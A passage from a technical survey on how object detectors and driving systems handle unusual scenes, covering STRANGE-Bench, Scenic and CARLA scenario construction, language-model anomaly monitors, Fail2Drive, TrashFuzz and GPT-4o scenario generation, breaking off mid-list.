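Gairola and colleagues first looked for an effect in existing MS-COCO photographs. For each class, which they call the anchor, they ranked the other classes by NPMI. They counted a photograph as typical if it showed the anchor with at least one class from the top fifth of the ranking and none from the bottom fifth, and as atypical if the reverse was true. This produced 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs.

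Models from all five families they tested did worse on the atypical photographs:

- detectors with a fixed list of classes
- detectors that search for whatever a text phrase names
- classifiers built on a vision model trained without labels
- models that match images with text
- language models that accept images

The gap ranged from 5.4 points for a large version of Co-DINO, which detects a fixed list of object categories, to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. The model families are scored differently, so these figures can't be used to rank them against each other.

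The comparison does not isolate companions as the cause, because the two groups contain different photographs. Objects in the atypical group might also be smaller or more often half hidden. The size of the gap also depends on the dataset used to compute NPMI. When the researchers took the statistics from a second dataset, Objects365, the gap shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but remained for every model they checked.

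### How STRANGE-Bench generates its scenes

To gain more control, and to include pairs that no photograph shows, Gairola and colleagues built a set of generated images called STRANGE-Bench. A toaster and a giraffe would pass through its five stages like this:

1. Sampling. A program picks the toaster as the anchor and the giraffe as an atypical partner. Scenes have up to five partners, all typical or all atypical.
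2. Layout and caption. A small language model assigns each object a place in the frame and writes a caption that names both objects and their positions. For about a fifth of the scenes, a rule-based program does the layout.
3. Rendering and annotation. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator, draws the scene from the caption. A segmentation model, SAM3, then looks for the toaster and the giraffe and outlines them, and these outlines become the labels. If SAM3 can't find both, the generator tries again, up to three times in all.
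4. Audit. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text phrases, checks for objects that nobody requested, such as a microwave that would give the toaster typical company. Two more models then repeat the check.
5. Assembly. The program drops incomplete scenes and cuts the typical and atypical groups to equal size.

Of the rendered scenes, 44.6% passed, leaving 5,523 scenes with 17,332 labelled objects. Objects in the typical and atypical groups closely match in size and position, except that single objects are somewhat larger on ordinary backgrounds. This is better control than the photographs offer, but it applies only to group averages. The set does not show the same object in both conditions, such as one toaster beside a microwave in one scene and beside a giraffe in another.

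The table gives scores for all labelled objects in a scene, using average precision for the detectors and F1 for the classifier. Both measures fall when a model misses objects or reports objects that are not there.

| Model | Alone, ordinary background | Alone, unusual background | Four typical partners | Four atypical partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, smaller version (detector) | 90.8 | 87.9 | 85.5 | 77.3 |
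| Grounding DINO (detector) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 90.9 | 87.2 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned (classifier) | 91.3 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

Changing the background alone makes little difference, but the classifier scores about 40 points lower with four atypical partners than with four typical ones. The two detectors score only 8 and 4 points lower, probably because a detector has to locate each object, while the classifier labels the whole image and can rely more on which objects usually appear together. Driving systems mostly use detectors, so the smaller drops are probably the better guide for them. Grounding DINO's result may be too favourable, though, because the same model had been used to audit the scenes.

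### Scale and a sampling rule

Training on more data did not narrow the average gap on STRANGE-Bench. At the same model size, the gap grew from 10.8 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to 14.7 for OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion. It also grew across three generations of DINO, from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9, though these generations differ in training method as well as data. With the same training data, larger models had smaller gaps. The gap fell from 16.5 points for a small OpenCLIP to 11.0 for a large one, and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3. The survey includes no large commercial VLM, so it is unclear whether even larger models would close the gap.

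Gairola and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by changing the training images. An existing technique cuts objects out of some images and pastes them into others, usually choosing the classes without regard to what the image already contains. Their rule, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, favours unusual partners. For an image whose largest object belongs to class a, the probability of pasting class j is

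P(j | a) ∝ exp(3.5 × A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With the numbers from the earlier example, a truck has A = 0.59 for a stop sign and a weight of about 7.9. A class that never appears with stop signs has A = 1 and a weight of about 33, so the program would paste it about four times as often as a truck. The full method also adds 7,805 generated scenes late in training and averages the resulting model with the one trained by ordinary pasting.

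The next table shows the gap between typical and atypical scenes after each kind of training. A negative number means the model did slightly better on atypical scenes.

| Training | DINOv3, photographs | DINOv3, STRANGE-Bench | Co-DINO, photographs | Co-DINO, STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Pasting real cutouts | 3.7 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| The same, with the rule | 4.0 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
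| Pasting real and generated cutouts | 4.1 | −0.7 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| The same, with the rule | 3.9 | −0.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The paper's headline improvements, 1.6 points on photographs and 23.0 on STRANGE-Bench, are the differences between the first and last rows for DINOv3. Most of that gain comes from pasting itself, and the rule adds only 0.2 and 0.1 points. The rule helps Co-DINO more, but Co-DINO still has a gap of at least 8.5 points on real photographs. For Grounding DINO, adding the rule to the mixed cutouts widened the gap on photographs from 5.6 to 6.0 points.

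Erasing the companions worked less well than varying them. When the researchers removed the partner from training images with two classes, DINOv3's gap on STRANGE-Bench fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and its gap on photographs grew slightly. Seeing objects by themselves in training did little to prepare the model for seeing them in unusual pairs.

### Do the models fail because the images look artificial?

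Like the detector, an image generator learns from photographs of ordinary scenes, so it might draw a toaster badly when the caption puts a giraffe next to it. The gap in the detector's performance would then measure the generator's weakness instead of the detector's.

Gairola and colleagues had people assess the scenes without knowing which group each came from. In one study, raters listed everything they could identify in 200 scenes. They named the anchor in 98.3% of scenes where it stood alone and in 97.3% of scenes where its partners came from classes that almost never appear in photographs with it. On the same scenes, DINOv3 with standard training fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. In another study, raters checked 330 scenes for realism, a recognisable anchor, correct boxes and unlabelled objects. Pass rates for typical and atypical scenes with the same number of partners differed by 2.2 points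 on average. Raters passed 93.4% of the scenes on realism, compared with 99.7% of MS-COCO photographs.

These studies used an earlier version of the set with weaker filtering, and only a handful of raters. They make it unlikely that visibly bad drawing explains the gap, but a flaw that people don't notice could still mislead a model. However, training with pasted cutouts from real photographs reduced DINOv3's gap from 22.2 to 4.3 points on the same test images, which would be surprising if hidden flaws in those images were the main cause. These results don't show whether failures on generated images also predict failures on real roads.

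### What NPMI leaves out

NPMI is based on how often classes share an image, not on how they are arranged. A scene with an upright stop sign beside a truck therefore gets the same score as one with the sign lying under the truck's wheels. The truck carrying traffic lights would not stand out either, because trucks and traffic lights often appear together at ordinary junctions. A written description could include the arrangement, and some measures of how unusual a scenario is start from text.

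Gairola and colleagues ran a limited test of whether arrangement matters. Some pairs have one dominant arrangement in photographs, such as a rider above a horse, while others vary freely. Objects in STRANGE-Bench are placed without regard to these patterns, so a model that relied on them should recognise the anchor less often in pairs with a dominant arrangement. DINOv3 instead recognised the anchor in 81.0% of scenes for the third of pairs with the most fixed arrangements and 71.4% for the third with the least fixed. The order was reversed on the earlier version of the set. The correlation was not distinguishable from zero on either version, and with 86 pairs in the current set, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A direct test would render the same two objects once in their usual arrangement and once in an unusual one. The researchers say their pipeline could do this, but they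 leave it to future work.

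## Simulator scenes built from ready-made objects

A driving simulator can show the same two objects in their usual arrangement and then in an unusual one, which is the direct test that Gairola and colleagues left to future work. Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator with ready-made towns, traffic, weather and sensors. CARLA also allows closed-loop tests, in which the car's steering and braking change what its sensors record next. A test on photographs can show that a detector reports the stop sign on a billboard, and a closed-loop test can also show whether the car brakes for it and where it stops.

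### From 3D model to labelled scene

Researchers build a scene such as the truck with the traffic lights in five steps:

1. Choose the assets. An asset is a ready-made 3D model that the simulator can place, here a truck and a traffic light.
2. Choose the unusual relation. The light goes on the back of the truck instead of on a pole.
3. Sample positions and orientations. A program draws the truck's distance, lane and heading from ranges that the researchers set, so one idea produces many scenes. Some researchers place everything by hand instead.
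4. Render the sensors. The simulator draws the camera image and traces laser beams through the scene to produce a LiDAR point cloud.
5. Export the labels. The simulator already stores the class, position and size of every object, so it can output exact boxes and outlines without a human annotator.

Anyone with the same files can repeat the scene. The labels describe geometry exactly, but they don't account for how an object's setting changes its meaning. A traffic-light model has the same class label wherever it is placed, so researchers still have to mark a light on a truck as one that drivers should ignore.

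### Scenic

Step 3 fails if the program places objects without rules. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of 12 cars placed uniformly at random. Some would face sideways or backwards, and others would occupy the same space. Someone testing unusual scenes may want a sideways car but never overlapping cars.

Scenic is a language in which a short program defines a distribution over scenes. One of the paper's examples puts a second car in front of the first:

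```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

The word `ego` stands for the ego vehicle, the car under test, whose sensors record the scene. The second line puts another car up to 10 m to either side and 20 to 40 m ahead. Anything the program doesn't specify takes a default value, so the ego vehicle starts at a random point on a road and both cars face the way traffic flows. Each run produces a different scene. The researcher can make an unusual one by overriding a single default, for example by turning the second car across the lane.

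A program for the fallen stop sign could look like this, with an invented class called FallenSign:

```
ego = Car
sign = FallenSign offset by (Range(-2, 2), Range(5, 40)),
    facing Range(0, 360) deg
require sign in road
```

The last line is a hard constraint, which every scene must satisfy. On a bend, a point 40 m straight ahead may lie in a field, in which case Scenic rejects the sample and draws again. If only 1% of samples satisfy the constraints, a scene takes 100 draws on average, so Fremont and colleagues also developed methods that exclude regions where no sample could satisfy them before sampling starts. A soft constraint only has to hold with a stated probability.

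Rejection also changes the distribution of scenes. On winding roads, distant points miss the road more often than near ones, so the accepted scenes will contain more nearby signs than expected from the range of 5 to 40 m.

The paper's examples specify an object's orientation with a single heading, a rotation about the vertical axis. This is enough to turn a car the wrong way but not to tip a sign over. To include a fallen sign, the researcher needs a 3D model that already lies flat or has to pass the tilt to the simulator as an extra parameter, which Scenic allows.

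After a failure, a researcher can also use the language to write the failed scene as a program, hold most of it fixed and vary one feature at a time. Fremont and colleagues started from a single image that a car detector had misclassified, traced the error to a general gap in the training set, and replaced part of the set to close it. In a separate experiment, they wrote a program for a hard case where one car partly hides another. The detector did much worse on these images, but it improved greatly when the researchers increased their share of the training set without changing its size.

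### The fallen sign in pixels

Distance matters a great deal for a sign on the ground. Take a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a stop sign 0.75 m across, centred 20 m away. If the sign is upright, its height in the image is

focal length × sign height / distance = 1,000 × 0.75 / 20 = 37.5 pixels

If the sign lies flat, its near edge is 19.625 m away and its far edge is 20.375 m away. The number of pixels between the horizon and a point on the road equals the focal length times the camera height, divided by the point's distance. The near edge is therefore 1,500 / 19.625 = 76.4 pixels below the horizon and the far edge is 1,500 / 20.375 = 73.6 pixels below it, so the sign is only 2.8 pixels tall in the image.

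| Distance | Upright sign | Flat sign | Flat as a share of upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 18.8 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 4% |
| 20 m | 37.5 pixels | 2.8 pixels | 7.5% |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 11.3 pixels | 15% |
| 5 m | 150 pixels | 45 pixels | 30% |

The sign's width hardly changes, so at 20 m the detector receives a reddish stripe about 37 pixels wide and 3 tall, with no legible letters or visible octagon. If the detector misses the sign, the cause may therefore be foreshortening, the flattening of a surface viewed at a slant, rather than the unfamiliarity of a sign on the ground. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop under hard braking, and at that distance the sign is still under 6 pixels tall.

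By the same arithmetic, the flat sign at 5 m is as tall in the image as an upright sign about 17 m away. If a detector finds the upright sign at 17 m but misses the flat one at 5 m, the miss isn't due to too few pixels. The sign also has to land face up, since its back is bare metal.

LiDAR has a similar problem. *SDAC*, a CARLA dataset by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, uses a simulated LiDAR with 64 beams spread over 28.8 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced and start 1.5 m above the road, four or five of them hit an upright sign 20 m away. The same sign lying flat covers 0.16 degrees, about a third of the gap between two beams, so most scans would miss it.

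### Billboards and trucks in CARLA

Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt the two Tesla incidents in CARLA. They designed 69 cases by hand and spread them across all the public CARLA maps.

| Scenario | Cases | Correct reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign at a junction | 10 | Stop |
| Ordinary traffic light | 10 | Obey the light |
| Stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster | 16 | Drive on |
| Truck carrying a traffic light | 18 | Ignore the light |
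| Aeroplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane | 15 | Pass with care |

Most of the objects in the last row count as familiar, though the row looks like a test of unknown objects. MS-COCO, the detector's training set, has classes for all of them except the robot.

The car had one forward-facing camera. The system read the positions of signs and lights that belong to the CARLA maps from the simulator. It used YOLOv8, a widely used detector, to find the added ones, and judged a light to be red, yellow or green by which colour filled the most pixels. The planner stopped the car briefly for any detected stop sign and responded to lights according to their colour.

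All the edge cases reportedly made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a freeway. The planner was designed to obey every detected sign, so the car was certain to stop once YOLOv8 reported the sign on the billboard. The experiment shows that the detector accepted pictured signs and carried lights as real, and what happens if no later component checks its detections. It does not measure how a commercial car would behave. The claim about unsafe stops is also hard to apply to the elephant and the other objects for which the planner had no rule.

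The main purpose was to test a monitor. Twice a second, OWL-ViT, the phrase-driven detector that Loukas and colleagues later used, turned the camera image into a list of objects with short descriptions such as "on the bridge". A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then answered four questions about each object:

- Is it common to see this while driving?
- Can it influence the car's behaviour?
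- Can the car drive safely near it?
- Can it cause an unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvre?

The prompt included worked examples, such as a pedestrian with a green balloon that a car might mistake for a green light. The model classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous based on its answers.

Elhafsi and colleagues compared this monitor with two standard ones. SCOD estimates how uncertain a detector is about the classes it reports. The Mahalanobis monitor measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary drives. The researchers set both to raise an alarm on 5% of the observations in ordinary drives.

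| Monitor | Billboard signs caught | Lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | False alarms in ordinary drives | False alarms in anomalous drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 32% | 12% |
| Language model with correct object lists | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 47% | 67% | 5% | 37% |

(The paper prints 37% for the language model's false alarms in ordinary drives, but its separate figures for signs and lights average to 32%.)

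SCOD's 13% on billboards is expected, since a detector can be certain of a pictured sign. The ranking reversed in a separate test on the detector's own mistakes in ordinary drives. SCOD caught 80% of them and the language model caught 9%, with similar false-alarm rates, so a car would need both kinds of monitor.

The comparison in the table favours the language model. In ordinary drives it raised far more false alarms than the 5% allowed to the other methods, mostly at normal traffic lights, where it raised alarms on 46% of observations. The counting rule also helps a monitor that raises many alarms, because a single alarm while the anomaly is in view counts as a catch. If an anomaly stays in view for three seconds, or six observations, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 12% of observations would catch it 1 − 0.88⁶ = 54% of the time, and one that did so on 32% would catch it 90% of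 the time. The language model's overall catch rate of 92% probably reflects some real skill but overstates it.

The language model caught everything when given correct object lists, so most of its mistakes began with OWL-ViT, which sometimes described a real stop sign as an image on a nonexistent billboard. However, a correct list makes the task easier because a phrase such as "truck carrying a traffic light" reveals the answer, as in the test by Loukas and colleagues. When the researchers reordered the objects in two scenes the language model had misjudged, it also reversed its verdicts.

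The simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, so these scenes combine an unusual load with an unusual vehicle. The car's perception system often failed to detect the truck at all, which may be why SCOD did so much better on trucks than on billboards.

### Comparing each view with normal drives

A language model is slow, and a verdict on the whole scene does not locate the anomaly. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, tried to solve both problems on the same CARLA scenes. Their monitor uses DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to turn each of 256 small patches of an image into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that describes its content. It compares each patch with a database of patches from normal drives:

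score of a patch = −(highest cosine similarity to any stored patch)

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and lower for embeddings that differ. A patch that resembles nothing in the database gets a high score, and the monitor marks it if the score passes a threshold. A filter then removes very small marked areas. In a second version, a detector and a segmentation model first outline each object, and the monitor averages the patches inside the outline so that it scores objects instead of square patches.

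Ronecker and colleagues counted every frame separately, which is stricter than the earlier rule. The table gives the share of anomalous frames caught, followed by the share of normal frames flagged. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received the images directly.

| Monitor | Lights on trucks | Billboard signs | Strange objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% / 6% | 12% / 3% | 62% / 8% |
| Patches, filtered | 37% / 38% | 4% / 33% | 57% / 33% |
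| Whole objects, filtered | 54% / 17% | 17% / 11% | 37% / 18% |

The patch version is useless on billboards because it flags normal frames eight times as often as anomalous ones. On trucks, it does no better than chance. The whole-object version is clearly better on trucks, but its 17% detection rate on billboards is barely above its false-alarm rate.

This happens because these monitors respond to visual novelty. Billboards also appear in the normal drives, so neither the billboard nor the sign is new. In the truck scene, the patch version sometimes marked only the Cybertruck, a model absent from the database, and not the traffic light. A method that judges each part of a scene separately will struggle when the anomaly is in how the parts relate, and Ronecker and colleagues suggest adding scene structure in future work.

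GPT-4o made different mistakes. It described one billboard with a stop sign as "an important safety reminder" and called the scene normal. That is a sensible reading for a person, but it overlooks what an automated planner might do. In another scene, it flagged the truck for standing at an angle and mentioned the traffic light only to say that its colour was unclear.

### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

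A planner with a fixed rule will always stop for a pictured sign. Newer driving models learn from demonstrations, so their reaction is harder to predict. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven of these models on 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that the models had not seen in training. There are 17 kinds of change.

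The benchmark combines a driving score D, which falls with infractions such as collisions, and a success rate S, the share of routes that the car completes properly. The combined score is their harmonic mean, 2DS / (D + S), which is zero if no route succeeds. On the changed routes, the combined score fell by an average of 16.3% across the seven models, and the success rate fell by 22.8%. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data lost only 1.7% of its combined score, so the changed routes are solvable.

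Some of the changes reuse familiar things that the car should ignore:

- Printed images. An advertisement or bus stop shows a picture of a child or a red traffic light.
- Passable obstacles. A mailbox stands on the centre line, for example, and leaves the lane free.
- Crowds. Many pedestrians stand on the sidewalk. In CARLA's standard scenes, pedestrians appear only when they are about to matter, so a model may have learned to brake for any of them.

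These belong to a category called robustness, together with construction sites outside the car's lane. The next table shows the combined scores of the four models that drove well on ordinary routes, and the change in each category.

| Model | Input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes | Things to ignore | Reasons to slow or stop | Obstacles to steer around | Unfamiliar manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
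| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | +4.1% | −5.6% | −27.1% | −46.6% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | −5.9% | −9.0% | −32.2% | −64.2% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 80.8 | 67.5 | −2.2% | −7.8% | −30.6% | −43.9% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object list from the simulator | 86.4 | 64.8 | −13.7% | −6.2% | −44.4% | −59.7% |

Objects that the car should ignore caused the smallest losses, 4.4% on average for these four. This is encouraging about false braking, but Gerstenecker and colleagues report only a combined result for the category, so normal driving past construction sites could mask a strong reaction to printed children. PlanT 2.0 had the largest loss. It swerved around the mailbox on the centre line, probably because small objects in that position are usually traffic cones in its training data. It receives object positions from the simulator and no camera images, so printed pictures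 hardly test it.

The models did much worse in other categories that also contain familiar objects. When only the large warning sign remained at a construction site, without the workers' cones, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the warning sign was removed. Both had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular arrangement of objects rather than a blocked lane. When parked cars stood at odd angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often reported the angle at which CARLA normally parks them. TransFuser++ sometimes got past anyway, so a test that scored only the driving would have missed the perception error.

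Pedestrians walking along the lane were harder still. SimLingo, which can also describe its actions in words, fell from 98.5 to 19.7 and hit pedestrians in 87% of these scenes. It often slowed down but described a car or cyclist that was not there.

One type of scene puts a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose LiDAR measures the wall as a solid surface. One wall in five shows no road, and a score of 0 means that the models failed at those walls too, so the picture alone doesn't explain the failures. SimLingo noticed one wall that showed no road and tried to change lanes around it, but the wall blocked both lanes and SimLingo crashed. In front of a printed road, it planned to drive on into the picture.

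Some pairs are better controls than others. The oddly parked car is paired with a normally parked car, so only the pose and position differ. The wall and the walking pedestrians are paired with an empty road, so their large losses measure the difficulty of an obstacle as well as its strangeness. A wall with an ordinary surface would be a better control for the printed wall.

### People on the ground, household objects and damaged cars

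SDAC, the dataset with the 64-beam LiDAR, includes 297 accident scenes in which a vehicle has overturned and a person lies on the road. Gong and colleagues trained three detectors on normal scenes, where people stand. The detectors found almost nobody in the accident scenes, where their average precision for people was 0.2 to 0.3 out of 100.

Some of these scenes include rain and fog, which could partly explain the poor results. Two segmentation models, which mark the pixels of each class, were also tested on a separate set with rain and fog. Their overlap with the true outline of people was 82 and 84% in normal scenes, 68 and 72% in rain and fog, and 3 and 2% in accidents, so weather explains little of the drop for people. It may explain all of the drop for cars, because the models did even worse on cars in rain and fog than on cars in accidents.

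People on the ground are also foreshortened, like the sign. But when the team retrained the detectors on flipped and rotated images, Faster R-CNN rose from 0.2 to 21.7 on people in accidents, while the other two detectors reached only 6 and 7. Retraining does not add pixels to the test images, so the unfamiliar pose caused at least part of the failure. The team did not test 3D detectors on these scenes because they usually predict only a heading and cannot describe an overturned car.

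In *AnoVox*, Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) cover mostly unknown objects. They placed 178 kinds of object, including an ape, an old television and a statue, in CARLA's streets, and added scenes in which the car ahead brakes suddenly. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they define what is normal by the training data, and they supply training data without the inserted objects. Their labels mark each anomaly in the camera image, the LiDAR points and a 3D grid, so methods that use different sensors can be compared. The two methods they tried performed very poorly. In one example, the LiDAR method gave a cow the same uncertainty as the ground, and its ordinary classifier labelled most of the cow as a car.

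Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues built CrashD, an older LiDAR dataset, in *3D-VField* by crashing simulated cars in various ways, scanning them, then repairing them and scanning them again in the same places. The dataset has 15,340 scenes and 46,936 cars. A detector trained on real German streets had an average precision of 65.2 on repaired cars of ordinary types and 43.7 on damaged ones. A dent changes an object's shape but not its arrangement, so the damaged cars are not semantic anomalies. CrashD is still an early example of a matched set because it includes repaired copies of the damaged cars.

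### Few assets, artificial images and simple sensors

A simulator study can be less varied than its number of cases suggests. The 18 truck scenes by Elhafsi and colleagues vary the map and the position but use the same Cybertruck. Fail2Drive's printed images show only a running child, in two sizes, and a red light. This lack of variety matters because, as Alcorn and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests, a network can learn to recognize a particular 3D model from every side and still fail on another object of the same class.

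The artificial look of simulated scenes can itself cause errors. Elhafsi and colleagues describe their elephants, boats and aeroplanes as cartoonish, so the Mahalanobis monitor may have flagged many of them because of their drawing style. The simulator's lighting may have led OWL-ViT to detect billboards that weren't there. Ronecker and colleagues had similar trouble with its successor, which detected one streetlight several times, and the resulting fragments then looked anomalous. Inserting objects in the same visual style as the rest of the scene, as in AnoVox, avoids the first problem, but the scene still doesn't look like a real street.

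Simulated sensors are also simpler than real ones. Bogdoll and colleagues left radar out of AnoVox because they found CARLA's version too naive to be useful. CARLA's standard LiDAR computes the strength of a returning pulse from distance alone, regardless of the surface it hit. Real stop signs have a reflective coating that sends much of the light straight back. A fallen sign could therefore appear as a bright patch in real LiDAR data, at least at close range, but in CARLA its few points would look like asphalt.

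## Scenes found by search or proposed by language models

Elhafsi and colleagues designed their 69 CARLA cases by hand, but hand-written scenes cover only a tiny part of what a street could contain. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten roadside positions that can each hold one of ten objects. Simulating all ten billion layouts for one minute each would take about 19,000 years. A language such as Scenic can sample these layouts at random, but it doesn't favour the few that cause trouble for the car, and a person still has to think of the scene's basic idea.

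Researchers have automated both coming up with ideas for scenes and choosing their layouts. A language model, or a program that reasons with formal rules, supplies the idea. A search program uses the car's reactions to choose the next layout.

### Moving bins and benches by the rules

Sun and colleagues wrote TrashFuzz, a program that rearranges ordinary roadside objects until a simulated car breaks a traffic law. They presented it in May 2026 at ICST, a software-testing conference. The car ran Apollo 7.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator.

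TrashFuzz describes each object by its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the right, its rotation and its type. One layout has a bench 25 m ahead and 2.6 m to the right. The object library also contains bins, trees, hydrants and trash bags.

Every layout has to satisfy 12 placement rules, which the researchers took from Singapore's guidance on street works and tree planting and from the advice of three waste companies. They include:

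- A fixed object, such as a bench, stands more than 0.6 m from a road with two or more lanes, and more than 10 m from a road with one lane.
- A tree stands at least 3 m from a lamp post.
- A bin stays off the road and leaves more than 1.5 m of the footpath free.
- Bins stand at least 0.5 m from each other and from other objects, with their wheels and handles facing away from the road.

Such rules describe what an authority permits, which may differ from what people actually do with their bins.

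Random placement of several objects rarely satisfies all 12 rules. When Sun and colleagues scattered objects over an area of 150 by 60 m in front of the car, 56% of layouts with one object were valid, but only 1.6% of those with seven were. If each object independently had a 56% chance of landing in a permitted spot, 0.56⁷ = 1.7% of seven-object layouts would be valid. Most invalid layouts therefore seem to fail because at least one object is in a forbidden place, such as on the road, rather than because objects conflict with each other. Rejecting invalid layouts, as Scenic does, would take about 60 draws for each valid layout of seven objects. TrashFuzz instead changes one object at a time and discards any change that breaks a rule.

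### A score for coming close to breaking a law

A search needs to know whether a change has brought the car closer to a violation. Sun and colleagues therefore use traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The formula "always (speed < 100)" means that the car never reaches 100 km/h. The logic also assigns each drive a number, called robustness:

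ρ = minimum over time of (100 − speed)

If the car's top speed is 90 km/h, ρ = 10, so the car obeys the law with 10 km/h to spare. A score of 0 or less counts as a violation. For two conditions joined by "and", the score is the smaller of their two scores, and for "or" it is the larger.

Under a simplified rule that the car must stay behind the stop line while the light is red, a car that stops 3 m before the line scores 3, and one that stops half a metre before it scores 0.5. A search can therefore detect that a bin has made the car stop closer to the line, even though the car has broken no law. One weakness is that the score mixes units. In a law about both speed and distance, a margin of 3 m counts as smaller than one of 10 km/h, although the two are not comparable.

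There may be several ways to break a law. A car that must drive faster than 10 km/h and slower than 100 can fail in either direction. TrashFuzz splits 24 Chinese traffic laws into 82 "violation goals" and scores each one separately, so that it doesn't pursue only the easiest violation. The search then works as follows:

1. Run the car through a layout and compute its score for every goal.
2. Make one new layout for each object by changing that object at random.
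3. Run the new layouts. If a score is 0 or less, save the layout and remove that goal from the list.
4. For each remaining goal, divide the change in score by the size of the change to the layout.
5. Build the next layout from the change with the largest result, and start again.

The calculation in step 4 is

G = (ρ(old) − ρ(new)) / (E(old) − E(new))

where E is the set of values that describes the layout. It needs only Apollo's outputs, with no access to its internal workings. The search is greedy, meaning that it always pursues the change that looks most effective at the moment. It ignores the sign of G, presumably because if moving a bin one way makes the car safer, moving it the other way may make it less safe. The formula makes less sense for changes of type, because the types are only numbered entries in a library. With five objects, each round takes six runs, so the limit of 620 runs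 allows about 100 rounds.

### What TrashFuzz found

TrashFuzz caused Apollo to break 15 of the 24 laws, including laws on traffic lights, lane changes, overtaking and turn signals. An earlier tool, LawBreaker, had made it break 14 of the same laws by changing how other vehicles and pedestrians behave. In most of the cases TrashFuzz found, Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed, and in others it drove aggressively. Sun and colleagues do not say how many cases of each kind there were, so the share of dangerous violations is unknown. In the most alarming case, an arrangement of bins led Apollo to report a red light as green.

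Some violations began when Apollo mislabelled objects. It sometimes took a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to move, or merged two neighbouring bins into one vehicle. In other cases, a few objects at particular positions apparently overloaded the traffic-light recognition, which then kept outputting the same colour whatever the light showed. The test computers could also have caused the overload. The team ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines and reproduced every problem at least three times, but says it can't fully rule this out.

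To compare search methods, the team also gave LawBreaker's search algorithm the same objects, placement rules and number of runs. The table shows how many of the 82 goals each method reached, averaged over four rounds.

| Objects added | TrashFuzz | LawBreaker's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.25 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 15.75 | 12 |
| 5 | 18 | 14 |
| 7 | 19.75 | 18.25 |

Apollo reached 7 of the goals with no added objects, so the 15 broken laws may include some that it also breaks on an empty roadside. TrashFuzz's lead is also small compared with the variation between rounds. With seven objects, TrashFuzz reached between 17 and 22 goals in its four rounds, while LawBreaker's algorithm reached between 15 and 23. A baseline of random but valid layouts would have been more informative, because it would show how much the search improves on hundreds of random attempts. Even then, the count would not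 measure how often Apollo fails on real streets.

There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond Apollo and LGSVL. Sun and colleagues placed objects at random in CARLA in front of Autoware, another driving system, which mistook a mailbox, a pine tree and a hydrant for pedestrians. This test does not show that layouts found for Apollo also mislead Autoware. A study reported by UC Irvine (2022), which used a test course on a university campus, found that boxes, bicycles, trash cans and traffic cones beside the road can make a driverless vehicle stop abruptly.

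These scenes hardly fit Elhafsi and colleagues' definition of a semantic anomaly. A bin on the sidewalk is ordinary, and Apollo's mistake is often about the bin itself. The placement rules also exclude more unusual arrangements, such as an object lying in the lane. But the search doesn't depend on these rules. With other objects and constraints, it could look for the distance and angle at which a fallen stop sign causes the worst reaction.

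### A tree of scenarios from GPT-4o

A search can adjust the fallen sign, but somebody has to suggest it first. Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models*, gave that job to GPT-4o. Aasi and colleagues published the work at a robotics conference in 2025, and it is an early example of a method that others have since developed further. It has six steps:

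1. The researchers explain to GPT-4o what an OOD driving scenario is and ask for examples.
2. They have it sort the examples into environmental ones, such as a fallen tree, and interactional ones, such as a deer running onto the road.
3. GPT-4o arranges the possibilities in a branching tree, where each path from the root to the end of a branch describes one kind of scenario. The first tree had 40 nodes.
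4. A second instance of the model proposes further scenarios. The first instance finds a branch that covers each proposal or changes the tree to make room for it. After 100 rounds, the tree had 77 nodes.
5. The researchers prune the tree to what CARLA's assets can show, which leaves 22 nodes and 13 paths. GPT-4o writes ten descriptions for each path, or 130 in total.
6. Another instance translates each description into a map, weather settings, positions relative to the ego vehicle and movements, which a program loads into CARLA.

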